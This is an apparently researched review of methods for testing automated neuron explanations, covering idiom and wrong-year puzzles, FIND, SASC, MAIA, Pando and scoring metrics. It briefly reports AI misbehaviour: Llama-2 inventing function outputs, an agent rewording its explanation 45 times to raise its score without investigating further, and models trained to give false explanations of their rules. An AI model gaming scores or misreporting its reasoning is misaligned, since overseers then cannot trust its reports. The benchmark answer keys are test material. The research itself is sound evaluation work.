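Lee and colleagues' project page shows GPT-4's answers to three puzzles. In one, the neuron fires on a word that replaces the usual word in a common idiom, such as "rock" in "kill two birds with one rock" (this example and those below are invented). In another, it fires on "historically inaccurate numerical years in the passage and nothing else", such as "1972" given as the year of the first Moon landing. In the third, it fires on "language related to something being stopped, prevented, or halted, but only when negated". This puzzle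 was probably based on a real neuron, because Leo Gao had found a "don't stop" neuron during OpenAI's project. He was also the first on the team to notice that the explanations were too broad.

All three puzzles combine a familiar category with a condition. The tokens that activate the neuron show only the category, either years or forms of "stop". Finding the condition requires the rest of the sentence, and the puzzle about wrong years also requires some knowledge of history.

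GPT-4 wrote three explanations per puzzle in each format. The table shows one of them, shortened, and how many of the three Lee and colleagues marked correct.

| Format | Replaced word in an idiom | Wrong year | Stopping, when negated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | substitutes for words in idioms or common phrases (3/3) | specific years in historical events (0/3) | verbs for ceasing or stopping (0/3) |
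| Summary | alternatives to the more common words in idioms (3/3) | incorrect historical dates (3/3) | negative sentences with "stop", in the present or future (3/3) |
| Highlight | idioms and their variations (0/3) | numbers to do with historic dates (0/3) | sentences with "stop" or a variant of it (0/3) |
| Highlight Summary | replacements for typical idioms (3/3) | incorrect historical dates or years (3/3) | an action that continues, often with "stop" in a negative sentence (3/3) |
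| Highlight Summary with values | literal translations of idioms (3/3) | historical years given inaccurately (2/3) | an action that continues despite difficulty, with a negated "stop" (3/3) |

Every wrong answer in the table has the same fault. It gives the category and leaves out the condition, which makes it too broad.

Oddly, Summary got nine out of nine and Highlight got none, even though Highlight's brackets show exactly where the neuron fires and Summary's list only shows which words it fires on. Adding the list to the brackets raised the score to nine. So the list seems to have helped GPT-4, though Lee and colleagues don't say why. They also don't say how they chose these three puzzles from the 19, and they may have picked ones where the formats differed most.

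The marking was fairly generous. A literal translation of an idiom is not the same as an idiom with one word replaced. The Summary answer for the last puzzle restricts the neuron to the present and future tenses, but the true explanation has no such restriction, so "They did not stop" should also activate the neuron. A stricter marker could have failed both answers.

### The same prompts on real neurons

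Lee and colleagues also tried the five formats on real neurons in GPT-2 XL. Five of the researchers rated the explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which format had produced each one, using the activations in OpenAI's online viewer. They gave each format 240 ratings per explainer. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, Original averaged 3.49 and Summary 4.31. With GPT-4, all five formats averaged between 4.27 and 4.40, and the differences were not statistically significant.

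Some of GPT-3.5's mistakes with the Original format differed from GPT-4's mistakes on the puzzles. For a neuron in layer 36, GPT-3.5's explanation with the Original format was about financial markets and economic conditions, and it got an average rating of 1.4. Its explanation with the Summary format was that the neuron responds to prepositions, specifically "to", and it got 4.8. The first explanation seems to describe the topic of the passages instead of the tokens that activate the neuron. Removing the columns of zeros may have made those tokens easier to spot.

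The results for simulation scores were similar. On neurons that OpenAI's method had explained reasonably well, Summary raised GPT-3.5's average score from 0.24 to 0.29. With GPT-4, the format made little difference. Original scored slightly higher on those neurons, but Lee and colleagues point out that the comparison favoured it, because they had selected neurons that scored well with that prompt. Its advantage disappeared on randomly chosen neurons.

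GPT-4's Highlight explanations looked about as good as the others on real neurons, although all nine were wrong on the three puzzles. The puzzles may be unrepresentative, but the raters had no true description to check against, and an explanation that is too broad can still fit everything a neuron fires on. If a real neuron fired only on wrong years, a rater who saw a page of highlighted years might give "numbers related to historic dates" a 4. The mistake is visible in the puzzle because someone wrote down the condition in advance.

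### Grading by embedding similarity

For the full set of 19 puzzles, Lee and colleagues used an automatic grade. An OpenAI embedding model turned the true explanation and each generated one into lists of numbers, $u$ and $v$, and the grade was their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

It equals 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each average below covers 57 explanations, three for each puzzle. The last column adds up GPT-4's marks on the three puzzles above.

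| Format | Similarity, GPT-3.5 | Similarity, GPT-4 | GPT-4 answers marked correct, out of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8418 | 0.8560 | 3 |
| Summary | 0.8495 | 0.8657 | 9 |
| Highlight | 0.8414 | 0.8601 | 0 |
| Highlight Summary | 0.8514 | 0.8636 | 9 |
| Highlight Summary with values | 0.8490 | 0.8640 | 8 |

The standard errors are between 0.004 and 0.005. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 in all five formats, by 0.012 to 0.019, so it very likely explained the puzzles better. The evidence that the formats differ is weaker. With GPT-4, Summary scored 0.0097 higher than Original. If the two averages were independent, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.007, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Both formats were tested on the same puzzles, so comparing them puzzle by puzzle might give a clearer result. However, the three explanations of each puzzle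 tend to resemble each other, so the 57 explanations carry less information than 57 unrelated cases would. Lee and colleagues describe the results as on the edge of statistical significance.

Even a precise average would be hard to interpret, because the similarities all lie in a narrow range. Explanations of neurons are all short English phrases about words, so an embedding model may place any two of them fairly close together whatever they mean. Suppose, for illustration, that right answers had an average similarity of 0.88 and wrong ones 0.83. An average of 0.8560 would then mean that 52 percent of the answers were right, and 0.8657 would mean 71 percent, or eleven more right answers out of 57. But if wrong answers were just as similar to the truth as right ones, the higher average would not show that more answers were right. Lee and colleagues don't report average similarities for right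 and wrong answers separately, so we can't tell from the figures which case applies.

Similarity scores may not reliably track correctness. With GPT-4, Highlight has a higher similarity than Original, although it did worse on the three marked puzzles. The gap is only 0.004, well within the noise, so it proves little. The wording of the answers is stronger evidence. "Verbs related to cessation or stopping" is wrong, but it shares its subject and much of its phrasing with the true explanation. One of the answers marked correct begins with "the persistence or continuation of an action", which sounds like the opposite of stopping. An embedding model could easily place the wrong answer closer to the true explanation than the correct one.

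On real neurons, where Lee and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's explanations with OpenAI's published ones, the range was not much wider. The average similarity was between 0.82 and 0.85 for randomly chosen neurons, and between 0.88 and 0.90 for the thousand neurons with the highest simulation scores. For random neurons, GPT-3.5's explanations had simulation scores of only about 0.1. A similarity of 0.85 is therefore compatible with an explanation that predicts almost nothing. (Two explanations of the same neuron may resemble each other because both describe the same misleading passages, so these figures don't show how similar unrelated explanations would be.)

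The false explanations in the puzzles would have allowed a better test. A program could compare each generated answer with the true explanation and all the false ones, then count how often the true one was closest. This would give a success rate with a known chance level. The extra comparisons would have cost very little, since Lee and colleagues put the price of comparing explanations at two cents per thousand neurons. The test wouldn't fix embeddings that fail to reflect a "not", but it would show how often that happens.

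### Why the test needs sentences that almost fit

The negated "stop" puzzle also shows how a scoring test can fail. Suppose the test has two sentences, "They will not stop singing" and "We do not stop here", and each word is one token. The neuron activates at 10 on both occurrences of "stop" and at 0 on the other eight tokens.

A simulator given the wrong explanation "words for stopping" predicts 10 on both occurrences and 0 elsewhere. These predictions match the activations exactly, so the correlation is 1.0. A simulator that applies the true explanation perfectly also gets 1.0, so the test can't distinguish the two explanations.

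Adding five random 64-token excerpts that don't contain "stop" or any similar word leaves the wrong explanation's score at 1.0, because it correctly predicts that the neuron won't fire on them. Adding more text of this kind wouldn't change the score either.

Instead of the random text, add two sentences in which nobody negates "stop", such as "The bus will stop here" and "Please stop singing right now". These are hard negatives. The test now has 20 tokens, with real activations that sum to 20 and predictions that sum to 40, because the wrong explanation predicts 10 on all four occurrences of "stop". The correlation is

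$$r = \frac{200 - 20 \times 1 \times 2}{\sqrt{(200 - 20)(400 - 80)}} = \frac{160}{240} \approx 0.67$$

The true explanation still scores 1.0, so the test now ranks the two correctly.

Real simulators make mistakes, which can make the true explanation score lower than its rival instead of tying with it. "Only when negated" is harder to apply than "words for stopping". Suppose the simulator, given the true explanation, predicts 10 on one negated "stop" but only 5 on the other, and correctly predicts 0 everywhere else.

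| Test text | "Words for stopping" | True explanation, applied with one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Two negated sentences | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| The same, with random text | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| The same two, with two hard negatives instead | 0.67 | 0.94 |

Without the hard negatives, the wrong explanation scores highest because it is easier to apply. Someone who chose among several explanations by score would then keep the wrong one.

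The score of 0.67 depends on how many hard negatives the test includes, so it doesn't measure how wrong the explanation is. With one hard negative instead of two it would be 0.78, and with eight it would be 0.41. Such a test can rank explanations of the same neuron, but its scores aren't comparable with scores from a different mix of sentences. Hard negatives also do little to expose explanations that are too narrow. The Summary answer about present and future tenses would pass this whole test. Catching it would require a past-tense sentence that makes the neuron fire, such as "They did not stop".

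A puzzle's writer can easily include hard negatives, because they know the condition and can assign zero activations by hand. For a real neuron, researchers first have to guess the missing condition.

### What happened to the puzzles after 2023

Lee and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, so their results give little evidence of how well a current explainer would do or whether the format it received would still matter. Nobody appears to have published a newer model's score on the puzzles. Later test sets of constructed cases are far larger.

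Some researchers have instead used the puzzles as worked examples in prompts. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at Transluce, a research organisation, described all 458,752 feed-forward neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their first explainer was GPT-4o mini, and each of its prompts included one of the 19 puzzles, chosen at random, with its true explanation. Simulation scores fell when prompts included more examples. Choi and colleagues suspected that the extra examples made the explanations less varied, which would leave fewer good ones to choose from, but they noted that this couldn't explain the drop when they sampled only one explanation.

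A puzzle can't test an explainer whose prompt includes that puzzle and its answer. The puzzles may also be in newer models' training data, since the answers have been public for years. New puzzles would be a better test of a current model.

Choi and colleagues also replaced OpenAI's columns with double braces around the strongly activating tokens, much as the Highlight format uses square brackets, and this improved simulation scores. But Highlight had led GPT-4 to overly broad explanations on all three displayed puzzles, and the text Choi and colleagues used for scoring was not well suited to catching that. They used the 20 excerpts with the highest activations and added five random ones to penalise broad descriptions. The random excerpts work for a description like "verbs", since any passage has verbs, but they would rarely work for "words for stopping". If such words made up one token in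 5,000, five excerpts of 65 tokens would contain one only about 6 percent of the time.

They built an interface for finding and steering neurons using the finished descriptions, and early trials also convinced them that precise descriptions matter. Someone who wants to steer a model needs to know the contexts where a neuron applies and the related contexts where it does not.

*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* addresses the problem for SAE features by searching for non-activating sentences that resemble the activating ones, which expose false explanations more effectively. Easier negatives are still used, however. In one of the tests in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026), a language model reads an explanation and writes 40 texts that should activate the unit and 40 that should not, and the prompt asks for the second group to be "completely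 unrelated to the feature". Like other tests on generated texts, this one can catch explanations that are too broad but will rarely catch those that are too narrow.

An explainer can also look for hard negatives itself before answering. Bills and colleagues raised their scores by asking GPT-4 to generate possible counterexamples and then revise its explanation using the neuron's activations on them. *Automating interpretability with agents* describes a more recent system in which Claude Haiku 4.5 investigates SAE features in Gemma-2-2B with a set of tools. Its task includes finding contrasting cases that do not activate the feature. Neither approach would work on a puzzle, because a puzzle has no network to run new sentences through.

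## Constructed functions and synthetic neurons with known behaviour

From 2023 onwards, researchers also built units that, unlike the puzzles, return a value for any input, so an explainer can try inputs of its own. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) has the largest set, with 2,275 functions compared with the 19 puzzles. *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) introduced 54 text functions to test SASC, its summarize-and-score method. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced 85 synthetic image neurons to test MAIA, its agent for experimenting on image models.

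### How the units work

FIND has 1,000 numeric functions, such as $ax + b$, $|x|$ or a sine wave with random parameters. Another 1,000 edit strings, for example turning "apple" into "elppa" or "abc" into "abd". The remaining 275 respond to the meaning of words, so they resemble neurons most closely.

Of those 275, 140 respond to a single concept, such as road transport or Greek mythology. An open language model, Vicuna-13B, receives the concept and an input word, with an instruction to answer 1 if they are related and 0 if not. The function returns

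$$f(x) = \frac{p_1}{p_0 + p_1}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the probabilities Vicuna assigns to the two answers. If these are 0.6 and 0.2, the output is 0.75. Sixty more functions respond to either of two concepts, in imitation of polysemantic neurons. The last 75 apply a factual relation, such as giving the capital of a country or the colour of a gemstone.

Schwettmann and colleagues made many of the functions harder on purpose. Most of the string functions combine two operations, and 15 percent of the numeric functions are sums or products of two formulas. Some numeric functions add random noise to every output. Others return a nearly constant value on part of their range, sometimes an interval only five units long. Fifty of the relation functions have an exception, such as returning "undefined" for countries in Asia. These exceptions imitate models that behave differently on some inputs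 because of bias in their training data.

SASC's 54 functions use an embedding model to measure how close a text is to a key phrase, such as "related to math". Each key phrase comes with a dataset of texts that it describes.

Each of MAIA's synthetic image neurons starts with a label written by the builder, such as "stripes". Grounding DINO, a model that locates things in an image from a text description, looks for what the label names, and a second model, SAM, traces its outline. The neuron's activation is the detector's confidence. Roughly half of the neurons respond to one concept. Others respond to either of two concepts, such as trains or instruments, and the rest respond to one concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

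When both concepts of an either-or neuron appear in a picture, the neuron's activation is the mean of the two confidences. Confidences of 0.9 and 0.5 would give an activation of 0.7, which is lower than the 0.9 for a picture with only the first concept. Under superposition, the contributions of the two concepts would add up instead. The synthetic neurons therefore have several triggers, as many real neurons do, but combine them differently.

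The answer key is exact for formulas and string operations, but less reliable for the functions that use Vicuna. People listed ten related words for each concept, and the functions returned 0.85 on average for those words and 0.08 for words from other concepts. But the function for "hiking" averaged only 0.38 on its related words, and the function for "the relationship of an element to its class" averaged 0.71 on unrelated words. An explainer that said this second function responds to almost anything would be right, but a grader following the key would mark the explanation wrong.

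### What the explainers recovered in 2023 and 2024

In FIND, the explainer is an agent whose prompt allows it to run the function on any inputs, any number of times, before writing a description. When GPT-4 investigated the function for road transport, it tried different forms of transport to find out whether the function responded to land, sea or air travel.

For numeric and string functions, the agent also writes code, which a program runs alongside the original. Numeric code passes if its normalised mean squared error,

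$$\text{NMSE} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x) - g(x))^2]}{\mathbb{E}[f(x)^2]}$$

is below 0.1 for $x$ between −128 and 128, where $f$ is the real function and $g$ is the agent's version. For string functions, the program compares the outputs on ten test inputs and requires exact matches.

A language model grades the written descriptions. In each round, it reads one description and three examples, one from the real function and two from other functions, and picks the example that fits the description. Each function gets ten rounds, and guessing would be right a third of the time.

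| Agent | Numeric, code | Strings, code | Strings, description | Concepts, description | Relations, description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 70B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

Llama-2 often made up the function's outputs without running it, so its descriptions mostly scored near chance. GPT-4 scored 0.56 on concepts, but that score may include correct guesses by the grader. If the grader guessed whenever it didn't recognise the right example, it recognised the example in only about 34 percent of rounds.

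Schwettmann and colleagues' main result is that the best agent failed to describe 48 percent of the functions adequately. This figure depends heavily on how one grades the string functions. Weighting GPT-4's results by the number of functions in each category gives a failure rate of 42 percent if the string functions are graded by description and 68 percent if they are graded by code.

GPT-4 usually found the general behaviour but missed the details. When a relation had an exception, it almost never found it. Limited testing probably explains much of this, since GPT-4 averaged only 4.1 exchanges with each function, although it could try several inputs per exchange. About fifty evenly spaced inputs would hit any five-unit interval between −128 and 128, so an agent that swept the range systematically would notice most of the corrupted intervals.

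These results are for models from 2023. There seems to be no published run of FIND with a model from 2025 or 2026, so its scores shouldn't be used to estimate what current agents can do.

In SASC, a program, rather than the explainer, chooses the inputs. It runs the function on every three-word phrase in a body of text and picks 30 at random from the 50 with the highest outputs. GPT-3 summarises these phrases into five candidate explanations, and SASC keeps the one that scores best on generated sentences. Singh and colleagues checked by hand whether the chosen explanation was essentially equivalent to the function's key phrase.

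| Source of the phrases | SASC | Summary only, without the scoring step |
|---|---|---|
| The function's own dataset | 88% | 75% |
| A dataset chosen at random from the 54 | 67% | 54% |
| Its own dataset, with noise added | 68% | 46% |

The scoring step helped most when there was noise, but Singh and colleagues added noise only while choosing phrases. A truly noisy unit would disturb the scoring too, so 68 percent may be too high for one.

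Some of the failures were close to the right answer. For the key phrase "derogatory", SASC returned "negative language and criticism". For "ungrammatical", it returned just "language", perhaps because a three-word phrase is often too short to show a grammatical mistake.

Atkinson and Feucht object that the phrases came from the same collection of datasets as the functions, which may inflate the results. The problem is clearest in the first row. For the function "related to math", the program searched texts about math, so even an explainer that ignored the function and summarised random phrases might have written "math". Researchers studying a trained neuron can't choose texts to match its concept, because they don't know it yet. The second row is a fairer test, though Atkinson and Feucht think the shared collection could inflate that result too.

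MAIA went up against an older method and against people. The older method, MILAN, comes from *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). It takes the image regions $E$ that activate a neuron and picks the description $d$ with the highest pointwise mutual information,

$$\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

The second term penalises descriptions like "objects", which are likely regardless of what the regions show. MILAN works from a fixed set of images and runs no experiments. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to write small programs that fetch the 15 images that most activate the neuron, generate new images or edit existing ones, and measure the activations. Eight interpretability researchers used the same tools to describe a quarter of the neurons.

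Online workers then saw the true label and two descriptions, and chose the description that matched the label better. For the label "tail", they might choose between "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The workers preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73 percent of trials, and the researchers' descriptions to MILAN's in 83 percent.

The workers preferred MAIA to the researchers in 53 percent of cases. Rott Shaham and colleagues give an error range of about a tenth of a percentage point for this figure. But the comparison covered only about 21 neurons, a quarter of the 85, and asking more workers about the same neurons doesn't enlarge that sample. If the workers mostly agreed on each neuron, the standard error would be close to 11 points, so the result is best read as a tie.

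### How the graders go wrong

Running the code removes any dispute about wording, but the pass mark can still be too lenient or too strict. One function might return $x$ everywhere except between 50 and 70, where it returns about 0. An agent that answers "$x$" misses the interval but still passes, with an NMSE of 0.055. If the true function is $\sin(x)$ and the agent answers $\sin(1.05x)$, it has recognised the sine wave and got its period wrong by only 5 percent. But the two waves go out of phase over the range, so the NMSE is about 2, which is worse than the score of 1 for answering 0 on every input.

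The grader that picks from three examples often lets vague descriptions pass. For example, suppose a function reverses a string and then changes every "a" to "b", so that "apple" becomes "elppb". The description "reverses the text" is incomplete, but a grader would still pick this example over "apple" becoming "APPLE". GPT-4 scored 0.82 for descriptions of string functions and 0.23 for code, and this leniency probably explains part of the gap. Exact matching also widens the gap, because one small slip in the code makes it fail.

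FIND's relation functions show the problem directly. GPT-4's descriptions scored slightly higher on relations with an exception than on those without one, even though GPT-4 had almost never found the exception. Only two of the ten rounds tested the exception, and a grader could answer even those correctly using a description that missed it. Given the description "maps countries to capitals", a grader may still judge "Peru, undefined" a better fit than "ruby, red".

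The wrong examples come from functions picked at random, so they are seldom close to the right one. For example, if the true concept is road transport and the description is "transport", the closest of the other 139 single-concept functions are transport in general, air transport and rail transport. If the two wrong examples are drawn from those 139 functions, only about one round in 23 includes any of these three, which could show that "transport" is too broad.

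FIND's grader is a version of Vicuna that Schwettmann and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. Given the true descriptions, it picked the right example in 96 to 99.8 percent of rounds, compared with 90 to 96 percent for GPT-4. Its training data included descriptions of the same functions, which may have raised its accuracy. Its grades for GPT-4's descriptions had rank correlations of about 0.9 with people's grades. This agreement doesn't make the test any stricter, because the people did the same three-way task and could pass a vague description for the same reasons.

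Schwettmann and colleagues also asked GPT-4 directly whether a description matched the true one. It judged "transportation" and "road transportation" to be the same function, and it rated a relation as highly similar to the same relation with an exception.

Forced choices, like those in the MAIA study, show which description is closer to the truth, but both might be wrong. MAIA could win every comparison with MILAN without describing a single neuron correctly. Singh and colleagues checked matches by hand, which gives an absolute success rate, but that rate depends on how close a match they required. They accepted "defining or explaining something" as a match for "definition", which a stricter reader might reject.

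Automatic similarity measures avoid that decision, but they can rank explainers differently. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) compared three explainers against people's labels for neurons in ResNet-152, an image classifier. Two measures ranked the paper's own method first, MILAN second and a method called CLIP-Dissect last. A third measure reversed this order. Singh and colleagues, however, found that average scores on a measure called BERTScore ranked their experimental settings in the same order as the hand check. BERTScore could still be wrong about a particular explanation, since only the averages were shown to agree.

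### Choosing inputs or receiving them

An agent can test a guess and change its mind, so one might expect it to beat an explainer that only reads a fixed set of examples. FIND allows a direct comparison. In one setting, the explainer got ten inputs and their outputs but couldn't run the function. In another, an agent started with the same ten inputs and could then run more. GPT-4's scores were:

| Setting | Concepts | Relations |
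|---|---|---|
| Agent with no examples | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Examples only | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Agent that starts with the examples | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The table shows that the non-interactive methods outperformed the agent on concepts, although Schwettmann and colleagues write in their introduction that the agent outperformed those methods. Running experiments did not improve GPT-4's results once it had the examples.

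The comparison isn't quite fair to the agent, however. People chose the ten inputs and always included two related to the function's concept. Having "spider" and "scorpion" on the list makes it much easier to identify a function that responds to arachnids. The agent had to find such words by itself, and it tended to start with simple ones like "apple", "dog" and "car", which are unlikely to reveal a function that responds to arachnids or *The New York Times*.

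For a real neuron, a program can supply those starting points by searching a large collection of text or images for high activations. MAIA often begins this way. Rott Shaham and colleagues found that it did worse than the full system when limited to only the top images or only generated ones. A better image generator also improved its descriptions, so weak tools were partly limiting its performance. They found that MAIA still needed human supervision because it sometimes drew conclusions from too few images or favoured evidence for its first guess.

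Experiments also cost more. When *Beyond Top Activations* reran MAIA with GPT-4o, a newer model, describing 100 neurons cost about $65 for one network and $116 for another. On the first attempt, MAIA produced no description for about 10 neurons in the first network and 20 in the second.

More recent results on trained units don't show a clear advantage for agents. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared an agent that uses Claude Haiku 4.5 with Delphi, EleutherAI's library, which writes an explanation in one step from activating examples. On 27 SAE features, the agent averaged 81.6 percent across detection, fuzzing and embedding scores, and Delphi averaged 83.8 percent. Human experts' explanations scored 67.6 percent. For one feature, an expert's explanation listed "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59 percent on detection, while Delphi's explanation, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5 percent.

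If the expert's list is accurate, the score favoured the less complete explanation. There is no known answer to check against, so the comparison can't establish whether the experiments failed to improve the explanations or improved them in ways the scores didn't reflect. The agent could also see its scores while it worked, which changed its behaviour. In one run, it reworded its explanation 45 times for a gain of about 2 percent without investigating the feature further. Running the same agent on constructed functions would show whether changes like these bring an explanation closer to the truth.

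Human-written explanations would be less useful as reference answers than behaviour known by construction. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), which examines agents that analyse how a model's components work together, found that apparent agreement with human explanations hid deeper problems in the evaluation. It also notes that an agent's conclusions can vary substantially between runs.

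### From constructed units to trained ones

Schwettmann and colleagues describe FIND as a test of "necessary, but not sufficient" capabilities. A method that succeeds on constructed units may still fail on real neurons, mainly because every constructed unit has a short description, which real neurons may lack. SASC assumes that every unit it explains has such a description, and Singh and colleagues acknowledge that SASC can't handle a unit that responds to an incoherent set of inputs.

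MAIA's synthetic neurons are also limited to concepts that an object detector can find. Rott Shaham and colleagues say they couldn't imitate real neurons that detect edges, or ones that respond to a visual pattern shared by different objects, such as the spokes of a bicycle wheel and the petals of a flower.

Their tests on trained networks suggest that this matters. The table gives the difference in mean activation between generated images that fit each description and unrelated ones, for ResNet-152 and for the image half of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. Activation scales differ between layers, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

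| Layer | MILAN | MAIA | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152, first layer | 3.85 | 3.75 | 4.67 |
| ResNet-152, block 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | −0.18 |
| ResNet-152, block 4 | 3.37 | 5.36 | 5.90 |
| CLIP, block 1 | −0.24 | 0.03 | −0.50 |
| CLIP, block 4 | 2.26 | 3.51 | 3.63 |

MAIA clearly beat MILAN in the late layers, as it had on the synthetic neurons. Late-layer neurons often respond to objects and their parts, much like the synthetic ones. In block 1 of both networks, none of the descriptions predicted the neurons' responses well, and the researchers' did worst, though the researchers described only a quarter of the neurons, or about four in ResNet's block 1. The test may be partly responsible, since a picture made from a written prompt gives little control over textures and edges. Either way, MAIA's success with "stripes" and "dog with a leash" gives little evidence of how well it describes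 block 1 neurons, though it is informative about late layers.

Singh and colleagues also applied SASC to trained units in BERT, an older language model. Earlier researchers had found these units with a method similar to an SAE and described them by hand. SASC's explanations got a higher explanation score than the human ones 61 percent of the time. SASC's averaged 1.6 standard deviations and the human ones 1.0. But the comparison favours SASC, because it picks the candidate with the highest explanation score and the people weren't trying to maximise that score.

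According to one human description, a unit responds to the word "park", including as a person's name. SASC's explanation is "names of parks". Sentences written to fit SASC's explanation would probably contain the word "park", so they could activate the unit even if the human description is correct. On the 54 constructed functions, explanations with higher scores were more often correct, but this may not hold for BERT, where nobody knows the right answer.

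Neuroscience has a rare known answer for units that nobody built. Many neurons in V1, an early visual area of the brain, respond to edges at particular angles. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes an automated pipeline that rediscovered this in macaque monkeys from instructions that contained no information about visual neuroscience. The pipeline also produced descriptions for V4, a later visual area whose neurons researchers understand less well. Its success in V1 is better evidence for the V4 descriptions than success on synthetic neurons would be, though V4 neurons may be harder to describe.

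Researchers can also train a whole model to follow a known rule, which brings the test closer to a real network. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2-2B to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Each copy followed its own hidden decision tree, which used between one and four of the ten facts in the prompt. Some copies also learned to explain their true rule, others learned to give a false explanation, and the rest received no training in explanation.

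GPT-5.1 received ten of a copy's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and wrote down the rule the copy seemed to follow. GPT-4.1 then applied this rule to new cases. When a copy gave truthful reasons for its decisions, asking for them worked at least as well as any tool. When it didn't, gradient-based tools, which measure how sensitive the decision is to each part of the prompt, raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and circuit tracing, which follows the influence of one feature on another through the model, did not reliably help. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, likewise reports that current tools for examining a model's internals don't clearly help interpretability agents.

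Zhong and colleagues consider the planted rules an easy case, and expect methods that struggle with them to do no better in a real audit. They don't claim that language models normally store their policies as decision trees.

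## Testing the scores on neurons whose concept is known

Researchers can also test a score on the output units of an image classifier, which learned their behaviour in training. If the classifier is accurate, a good score should rank the name of a unit's own class above every other class name. If it doesn't, either the score is flawed or the unit did not learn its class properly.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 scoring metrics on units like these. They also used a bird classifier with a hidden layer in which each unit learned a human label, such as a wing colour. For language, they used the output units of GPT-2, each of which predicts a particular next token.

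### Every score as a comparison of two lists

Oikarinen and colleagues showed that most scoring methods, though they look very different, compare two lists of numbers. The activation vector $a$ holds the unit's activation on every input. The concept vector $c$ holds a number from 0 to 1 for each input, indicating how much the explanation applies to it. A score is a function $s(a, c)$ of these two vectors.

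Their example is a neuron that fires on pets. On pictures of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, its activation vector is (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The concept vector for "dog" is (1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0), and for "animal" it is all ones. "Dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67, while "animal" has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1. A researcher who looked only at recall could not tell "animal" from "pet". Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of inputs where both vectors have a 1 by the number where at least one does. The IoU is 1 for "pet", 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

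In these terms, people who judge whether an explanation fits a neuron's top images measure only recall. In simulation scoring, $c$ is the simulator's predictions and the metric is correlation. When a model generates inputs from the explanation, $c$ is 1 for those inputs and 0 for all others. Evaluations can also differ in which inputs they use and whether they compare whole inputs, single tokens or pixels.

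Separating these choices lets researchers test the metric alone. Oikarinen and colleagues took $c$ from the dataset's labels, so no simulator or human rater could add mistakes. The framework covers explanations of what activates a unit but not of how the unit affects the output, and they regard this as perhaps the framework's biggest limitation.

### Damaging the labels

Oikarinen and colleagues ran two sanity checks that damage the correct concept vector, which should lower the score. The missing labels test deletes each positive label with probability one half, to imitate an explanation that is too narrow. The extra labels test marks random inputs as positive until the number of positive labels doubles, to imitate an explanation that is too broad.

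To see how a metric can fail, take 1,000 images, ten of which show an accordion, and a unit that outputs 1 on those ten and 0 on the rest. With the correct labels, recall, balanced accuracy, F1 (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) and correlation all equal 1. Now add the label "accordion" to ten other images at random:

- Recall is still 10/10 = 1.
- Balanced accuracy is ½(10/10 + 980/990) = 0.995.
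- F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67.
- Correlation is 0.70.

Half of the labels are now wrong, yet recall has not changed and balanced accuracy has barely moved.

The table gives the share of units whose score fell by more than 0.001. Each metric runs from 0 to 1. The figures are averages over eight sets of units, six from image models and two from GPT-2.

| Metric | Score fell with labels missing | Score fell with extra labels |
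|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| AUC, explanation predicts activation | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| AUC, activation predicts concept | 52.8% | 100.0% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99.4% | 99.9% |
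| Correlation, top and random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% |

A metric passed if it averaged above 90 percent on both checks, for these units and for simulated units that matched their concept perfectly. Five passed: F1, IoU, the area under the precision-recall curve, cosine similarity and correlation. For some metrics, a figure near 50 percent is about the worst result possible. Deleting labels at random doesn't change precision on average, for example, so precision rises about as often as it falls.

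Most of the failures come from rare concepts. For a unit that matches its concept perfectly and fires on a fraction $\gamma$ of inputs, doubling the labels lowers balanced accuracy by

$$\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma$ = 0.1 the drop is 0.056, but with $\gamma$ = 0.001 it is 0.0005. F1 drops by a third no matter how rare the concept is. This difference matters a great deal for SAE features, which fire on very few inputs. Oikarinen and colleagues do not cover detection, but it should have the same problem when it relies on balanced accuracy or AUC.

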